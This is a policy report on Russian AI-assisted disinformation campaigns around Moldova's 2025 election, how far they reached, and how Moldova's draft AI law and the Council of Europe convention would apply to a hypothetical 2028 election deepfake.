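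The Moldovan think tank WatchDog.MD found 2,167 automatically generated Facebook pages with names like "WealthWave Innovations", some of which ran ads for Shor's causes. The pages' profile photos came from dating sites, although an image generator could have made new ones that were harder to trace.

### How far did it reach, and did it matter?

Recorded Future rated several of these operations on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories. Category 1 covers content that stays in one community on one platform. Category 4 covers content that has crossed into another medium, such as newspapers, Category 5 covers content that celebrities or other public figures have spread, and Category 6 covers content that has led to a policy response or a call for violence. The ratings apply to each network as a whole, including its work outside Moldova.

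| Operation | Use of AI | Recorded reach | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Overload | Imitating Vodă's voice | No total available | Mostly 2, with isolated cases up to 5 |
| Operation Undercut | Presenters and video | Over 113,000 views for one TikTok video | 2 |
| Foundation to Battle Injustice | None identified | Hundreds of thousands of views per claim | 3, occasionally 4 |
| Pravda Moldova | Possible effect on chatbots | 86 visits in April 2025 | No higher than 4 |
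| Paid posting network | Help with writing posts | Over 55 million views | Not rated |
| Former Sputnik Moldova editor | Translating and rewriting | About 2,090 views for one post | Not rated |

The figures measure different things, so they can only be compared roughly. Even so, wide reach seems to have come from paid staff and established influencers, and there is no sign that the operations with the most visible use of AI reached a wider audience than the others.

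Recorded Future found limited evidence that the operations it studied had meaningfully influenced voters. It published this finding on 3 September, almost four weeks before the vote, and did not study the paid posting network. That network was still posting heavily, with 44% of the posts DFRLab collected dating from July to September.

PAS won 50.2% of the vote and 55 of the 101 seats, eight fewer than in 2021 but still a majority. The pro-Russian Patriotic Electoral Bloc came second with 24.2% and 26 seats. Recorded Future had expected the operators to focus more on lowering turnout and raising doubts about the result than on securing a pro-Russian majority. Turnout was about 52%, up from 48% in 2021. The operations therefore failed in their most obvious aims, although nobody can tell from the result how PAS would have done without them.

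The authorities also changed who could compete. When the election commission refused to register several of Shor's parties, the paid network switched to promoting Moldova Mare, led by Victoria Furtună. Just before election day the commission excluded that party too, which left the network without its candidate and gave the party very little time to appeal. ODIHR's observers judged the election competitive but marred by foreign interference, illicit financing, cyberattacks and disinformation.

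People's reasons for believing such messages may matter more than the technology. Kevin Limonier and Maxime Audinet did fieldwork in Gagauzia in summer 2025 for IRSEM, the French defence ministry's strategic research institute. Their *The Last Mile of Russian Interference* (2026) found that circulation alone could not explain why people accepted pro-Russian messages. People accepted them partly because they felt, justifiably or not, that the rest of the country had sidelined Gagauzia politically, socially and culturally. Some residents also watched banned Russian channels using clandestine equipment. LibMod's *The Russian FIMI Playbook in Moldova* similarly argues that Russian operations mostly exploit existing problems, such as corruption and poor public services.

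Findings from Gagauzia may not hold for Chișinău or the diaspora. But if the findings are right about Gagauzia, deleting every deepfake would change few minds there, and blocking more media could strengthen the sense of exclusion. Limonier and Audinet argue for a response that goes beyond security measures.

### When a correction helps the fake

Overload's operators send their fakes to journalists. Most of the original posts stay within the network, so a newspaper that debunks one may introduce it to far more people than had already seen it. Recorded Future, which counts even hostile coverage as Category 4, thinks Overload very likely owes most of its success to this secondary exposure.

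That rating should be read with care because it measures how widely a story spreads, not how many people believe it. A reader who first sees the Vodă video in an article explaining the deception is less likely to be fooled than one who finds it on Telegram. A correction is riskiest when it repeats a vivid accusation that readers remember better than the correction itself. Staying silent is also risky, since a government can hardly ignore a false statement attributed to its own spokesman.

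Recorded Future recommends that journalists explain the method instead of dwelling on the claim. They should archive the evidence and remove links, hashtags and video that would send more people to the original. Waiting to cover a fake until it has spread on its own would also make sense, although a newsroom can easily misjudge that moment in the last days of a campaign.

### The response in 2025

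At Moldova's request, the EU sent a hybrid rapid response team to help counter foreign interference before the vote. Such teams are temporary groups of specialists, available to member states and partner countries under rules the EU agreed in 2024. The team added to the work of the StratCom Centre and the longer-term EU Partnership Mission.

The EU could do less about the platforms because the Digital Services Act, which binds them in neighboring Romania, does not apply in Moldova. As in 2024, Moldova depended on their voluntary cooperation. TikTok told the BBC that it had taken extra security measures for the election. Meta did not respond to the BBC's findings.

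Google had closed more than 1,000 YouTube channels since June 2024 for taking part in coordinated operations against Moldova, according to Value the Markets' *Moldova's election faces AI-driven disinformation from Russia*. The article also reports that Expert Forum, a Romanian think tank, tracked 100 inauthentic TikTok accounts with 13.9 million views between 5 August and 4 September, and later found a matching network on Facebook. A researcher quoted in the article asked why big companies could not find what a couple of people at a non-profit had found.

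The platforms had taken down most of the paid network's accounts by 24 September, but the accounts had already collected 55 million views. Undercut's operators replaced suspended accounts with new ones. EDMO's *Republic of Moldava two days before the elections* (2025) reports that the state had blocked more than 100 fake news sites by the last days of the campaign. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, recommends that Moldova monitor digital campaign spending and keep a public register of political ads. These measures would have helped with Moldova24's cheap advertisements, but much less with posts that looked unpaid and were written by people paid through a Russian bank.

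### Warnings about the next elections

In July 2026 Alexandru Musteața, the head of Moldova's Security and Information Service, warned that Russia had begun preparing for the next elections. BlackSeaNews' *Спецслужба Молдови заявила про підготовку Росії до втручання у майбутні вибори* reports his view that TikTok had replaced Telegram as the main channel for disinformation. Manipulation on Facebook had also increased, and operators were setting up short-lived websites. Their aim was to weaken trust in the army, police and courts. The article does not mention AI.

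Musteața also said that Russia was using online and telephone fraud to collect personal data, which could later help it recruit people. That concern became more pressing in October, when attackers stole personal information from government systems.

Liliana Vițu, the StratCom Centre's director, expects Russia to rely more on people with Western degrees who appear pro-European to spread its messages (Colun, 2026, *Liliana Vițu, despre noile tactici ale Rusiei*). Such people would be harder to recognise than a network of copied posts, and a rule on labelling deepfakes would not apply to them.

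During the late 2026 campaign for governor of Gagauzia, at least 20 TikTok accounts were sharing the same content about the Socialist candidate, Fiodor Gagauz, according to Cauliuc (2026) in *Candidatul PSRM la funcția de bașcan, promovat artificial pe TikTok*. Some of the accounts had appeared on 16 October, the day he launched his campaign. Earlier that month, Musteața had argued that Russia could no longer set the rules of elections in the region because national law now applied (Pro TV, *Rusia nu mai poate influența procesul electoral din UTA Găgăuzia*, 2026). By 10 November he was describing "very interesting" Russian activity there, without giving details, and warning of three election years ahead (Ursachi, *Șeful SIS avertizează asupra intensificării acțiunilor Rusiei de influențare a alegerilor*, 2026).

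The Socialists lost the election for governor of Gagauzia to Alexandr Stoianoglo, their own presidential candidate in 2024, who won 58.71% of the vote, according to Meduza's *Moldova's former prosecutor general elected governor of Gagauzia* (2026).

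## From the Council of Europe treaty to a draft AI law, 2024 to 2026

Moldova still had no law on AI when Gagauzia voted in late 2026. It made its first formal commitment on AI on 5 September 2024, when it signed the Framework Convention on the day the treaty opened for signature. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, drew up the treaty to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law as governments and companies adopt AI.

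### The Framework Convention

The Convention binds the states that ratify it, and the EU can also join in its own right. It covers what public authorities do with AI and what private firms do with it on their behalf. For all other private activity, each party must declare whether it will apply the Convention's obligations directly or take "other appropriate measures". Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, lists the declarations under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Norway chose to apply the obligations to private firms, Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU will rely on its AI Act. Moldova had made no declaration by June 2026.

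A state does not have to apply the Convention to activities that protect its national security, as long as the activities respect international law and democratic institutions. The Convention does not cover national defence. The national security exception could matter a great deal in Moldova because the government treats disinformation as a security threat. For example, if the Security and Information Service used AI to choose which websites to block, Moldova could argue that the Convention did not apply.

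Article 5 of the treaty, on democracy, requires each party to try to prevent the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions and processes, and to protect people's access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely. Another article calls for measures to help people identify AI-generated content. But the treaty lets each state decide how to comply, and it has no court and no fines. Parties report to a conference made up of the parties themselves. Russia, which the Council of Europe expelled in 2022, has not signed.

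The Convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. The EU ratified it in Chișinău on 15 May 2026 and in June was still the only one of the 20 signatories to have done so. Moldova had signed but not ratified. The EU does not count as one of the three members, and none of its 27 member states had signed separately, so the three will probably have to come from the 14 other Council of Europe states that have signed. Moldova's ratification would therefore be more useful than the country's size suggests. Within Moldova, it would change little until parliament passed a law with specific duties.

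### The first bill and the pause

The digitalization ministry published a non-binding White Paper on AI and data governance in October 2024. Its many recommendations included enabling the government's cloud to run AI models and legally allowing data to be sent abroad to services such as OpenAI's. A later planning paper from the ministry, *Conceptul Programului Național privind Inteligența Artificială și Guvernanța Datelor pentru anii 2026-2030*, describes the White Paper as "declarative" and says that Moldova still lacked an AI law and an authority to supervise AI.

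The ministry had started work on an AI law but suspended it in 2026 on the European Commission's advice, while the EU was revising its own AI Act. Rudenco reports in *European Commission Delays AI Law Adoption in Moldova* that Michelle Iliev, the ministry's state secretary for digitalization, said there was no point in doing the work twice. The ministry put a data management bill on hold for the same reason. Iliev said the two were connected because rules for AI depend on rules about who may share and process data.

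The advice was sensible, because a candidate that copies an EU law just before the EU changes it soon has to amend its own version, and Moldova's small ministry has many other laws to write. The pause left Moldova without a bill for some months, but it does not explain most of the delay that Moldovans now face. The ministry had a new draft ready four months after the EU finished its revision, and then set the starting date more than a year ahead.

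In April 2026 the government also set up a sub-council on AI that brings together ministries, researchers and civil society groups. Its tasks included adapting the EU AI Act to national law and deciding which body would enforce it, according to Logos Press' *Moldova launches AI policy coordination platform*.

The EU's revision of the AI Act, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, became law in July 2026. *Regulamentul omnibus în domeniul digital privind IA* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) was meant to make the Act simpler to apply. It postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems, such as those employers use to choose staff, and gave providers of AI generators already on the market a few more months to start marking their output. It also banned AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent.

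### What the draft would change

The ministry put its new draft out for consultation on 24 November 2026 and is accepting comments until 8 December. Moldpres' *MDED propune cadrul legal privind utilizarea inteligenței artificiale* describes it as a partial transposition of the amended EU AI Act, adapted to Moldova's status as an EU candidate.

Under the draft law, a public authority that uses AI in a decision would have to tell the person affected. A human would have to make any decision with legal effects and be responsible for it, and people could ask for an explanation and complain. Tribuna's *Proiectul de lege privind inteligența artificială* (2026) adds that public institutions could not make an unfavourable decision by purely automatic means. These rules would matter more as the state automates its services. The chatbot that the ministry is building for the EVO portal would have to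 make clear that it is a machine.

The draft would also ban several practices outright:

- subliminal manipulation
- social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people by their behaviour and treats them worse for a low score
- emotion recognition at work and at school
- abusive biometric surveillance
- intimate deepfakes made without consent

Most of the draft's rules would start two to three years after their EU equivalents.

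| Rule | EU AI Act, as amended | Moldova's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Most bans | February 2025 | 1 January 2028 |
| Transparency duties, including deepfake labels | August 2026 | 2029 |
| Duties for high-risk systems | December 2027 and August 2028 | Company duties phased in up to 2031 |
| Highest fine | €35 million or 7% of global turnover | 2 million lei (about €100,000) or 1% of global turnover |
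| Highest fine for breaking transparency duties | €15 million or 3% of global turnover | Probably 1.5 million lei (about €75,000) or 0.75% of turnover |

The lower Moldovan fine applies to breaches of rules other than the bans, according to Popa (2026) in *Companiile care manipulează cu inteligența artificială riscă amenzi*. For large companies, the EU's ceiling is the higher of the two amounts. If Moldova follows the same rule, a company like Meta could be fined 1% of its global turnover, which would be a serious sum, whereas the fixed amount would be negligible for it. Popa also reports that for the first three years the authorities would mainly issue warnings and give offenders time to correct their breaches.

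A slow start has some merit, because most Moldovan companies have no staff who know the EU rules, and the regulator has to learn them too. Iliev told Moldpres that the law would give companies "time to grow, to test and to adapt". But the delay helps exporters less than it seems to, because the EU AI Act already covers foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU. Moldova IT Park's residents, who earn most of their money abroad, may have to meet the EU rules years before the Moldovan ones.

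The draft would require a regulatory sandbox to open by 1 January 2029, where companies could test AI systems under a regulator's supervision. Moldova would also recognise the documents and reports of Moldovan companies that had been through a sandbox in the EU, so they would not have to repeat the work at home. However, Moldovan law cannot require EU regulators to accept results from the Moldovan sandbox.

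The timetable may also be hard to fit with accession. The authorities had aimed to finish most of the legal and institutional preparation between 2025 and 2027, according to Ciobanu in *#EUexplained. Artificial Intelligence*. The draft would take effect just after that, so Moldova will have no AI enforcement to show the Commission under Chapter 10 before 2028. The government hopes to join the EU by 2030. EU regulations apply directly in every member state, so if Moldova joined on time, any duties it had postponed until 2031 would apply at once unless it negotiated a transition period.

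### A political deepfake in 2028

Two days after the consultation opened, Iliev defended the draft on the public channel Moldova 1. She said AI was "in a jungle" and cited cyberattacks, identity theft and deepfakes, according to Moldpres' *Republica Moldova pregătește o lege pentru protejarea cetățenilor de deepfake-uri*. She argued that the state cannot punish something that no law regulates. That is only partly true, because hacking and fraud are crimes with or without AI. The argument is stronger for deepfakes, many of which break no existing rule.

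Moldovans will next elect a president in the autumn of 2028. A week before the vote, an anonymous Telegram channel could post a video, made in Russia, in which a leading candidate seems to withdraw. Supporters of a rival could then copy it to TikTok and Facebook. This scenario is realistic because the fake Sandu resignation of 2023 was very similar.

The draft's ban on deepfakes would be in force by then, but it covers only intimate ones. It could apply to a fake sex video of the candidate but would not apply to a fake withdrawal announcement, however many votes the candidate lost as a result.

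The ban on manipulation would also be in force. The EU's version covers AI systems that use subliminal or deliberately deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in a way that is likely to cause significant harm. A lawyer could argue that a fake withdrawal video does this, but the argument would be difficult to win. The authorities would have to show that the video had seriously impaired voters' ability to make an informed choice and that the harm was significant, and they would have to do so within a week for the decision to be of any use in the campaign.

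The duty to label deepfakes fits the case much better, but it would not apply until 2029, a couple of months after the presidential election. Of Moldova's next three national campaigns (local elections due in 2027, the presidential election, and a parliamentary election due in 2029), only the last would take place with the rule in force. The EU's own rule has applied since August 2026. Genunchi (2026), in *UE introduce noi reguli pentru conținutul generat de inteligența artificială*, explained to Moldovan readers that the EU rule was meant to help people recognise artificial content.

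Moving the date forward to 1 January 2028 would be easy during the consultation, but it would not solve the problem of enforcement. Under the EU rule, a company that supplies an AI generator must build in a mark that software can read. A person or organisation that uses the generator to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, unless the use is purely personal. In this case, the duty to disclose would fall on the people in Russia who made the video. They would be trying to deceive voters, so they would be very unlikely to comply with a Moldovan labelling law.

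The EU AI Act covers people outside the EU if someone uses their system's output inside it, and Moldova could write the same rule into its law. ARCOM, the communications regulator, would still need to know whom to fine, and no public evidence establishes who was responsible for the November 2023 fakes. Even if ARCOM identified the person responsible, Moldova could not collect a fine from someone in Moscow, where Shor remains out of its reach.

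The duty on suppliers is more promising because many of them are ordinary companies with customers in the EU, such as VEED, which probably supplied Operation Undercut's presenters in 2025. If such a company marks its output to comply with EU law, output used in Moldova should carry the mark too, and a platform or fact-checker could look for it. This would help in 2028 whatever date Moldova chose. It would not stop a careful operator, who could use a freely downloadable model that adds no mark, or play the video on one screen and film it with a phone.

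Neither duty requires TikTok or Telegram to find the video and take it down. In the EU, the Digital Services Act addresses this problem by requiring the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they pose to elections. Moldova's digitalization ministry has drafted a national law on digital services with American aid money and advice from the communications regulator and the Audiovisual Council, according to the ministry's *Nota de fundamentare la proiectul de Lege privind serviciile digitale*. Such a law could give Moldova a legal basis for its requests to platforms, but the country would still have less leverage than the EU. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its global turnover and represents a market of about 450 million people, nearly 200 times Moldova's population.

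In 2028 the state would probably respond much as it did in 2025, with measures that do not depend on the AI law. The candidate would deny the story and the StratCom Centre would warn the public. The security service could ask internet providers to block websites that carried the video, and officials would ask the platforms to remove it.

The draft would have even less effect on the paid posting network that DFRLab and the BBC exposed in 2025. The EU rule requires a label on some AI-written text about matters of public interest, but makes an exception if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A recruit who reworked ChatGPT's draft, as the organisers wanted, and posted it under their own name could reasonably claim this exception. Election finance laws suit that kind of operation better, since the clearest offence was the secret payment.

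### Who would enforce it, and with what

ARCOM would be the national coordinating authority for AI and the single point of contact. Iliev said the first stage would be to get ARCOM working as supervisor and to create a register of AI products developed in Moldova, including those meant for export. Starting with local companies is reasonable because they are easy to find and usually want to stay on good terms with the state, but they are also the developers least likely to be making Russian deepfakes.

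Choosing ARCOM has advantages because it already regulates telecoms companies, so it knows the networks and has experience of inspections and technical standards. But judging whether a video misleads voters is closer to the Audiovisual Council's work on television than to telecoms regulation. It is also politically riskier, as the arguments over the suspended TV channels showed. If ARCOM had to rule on a candidate's video during a campaign, the losing side would probably accuse it of favouring the government.

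The ministry acknowledges in its planning paper that the shortages of specialists, computing power and research money that hold back the IT industry also affect the state. It also says that good government data is hard to get and that few companies outside IT use AI. UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, has supported a separate assessment of Moldova's readiness for AI, which Ciobanu describes as a benchmark for later projects.

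The government's response is a national AI programme. Under the planning paper, the ministry was to write a programme for 2026 to 2030 in the second quarter of 2026. The version sent for consultation with the draft law starts a year later and covers 2027 to 2030, according to Jurnal TV's *Republica Moldova urmează să adopte cadrul legal care va reglementa utilizarea inteligenței*.

Alongside regulation, the ministry was working with partners in Brussels in 2025 on a medium-sized AI centre that would offer computing and AI tools to start-ups, universities and researchers, according to Moldova Live's *Moldova to Establish an Artificial Intelligence Excellence Hub*. Ciobanu dates the launch of Moldova AI Hub, a partnership of ministries, universities, international organisations and IT companies, to September 2025. However, Moldpres' *Premierul Vasile Tofan a participat la evenimentul de lansare*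 reports that Prime Minister Vasile Tofan attended its launch event in October 2026. The partners probably announced the project in 2025 and formally opened it a year later. At the event, Tofan called AI a chance for Moldova to skip stages of technological development.

The programme's initial budget is about 46.8 million lei, or 2.3 million euros, for digital public services, AI skills and business innovation. This does not include supervision, so ARCOM would presumably need separate funding. According to the planning paper, approving the programme would not by itself secure money in the state budget. Even the full budget would employ only about 19 people for the programme's four years at the IT Park's average pay of around 2,500 euros a month, with nothing left for computers or training.
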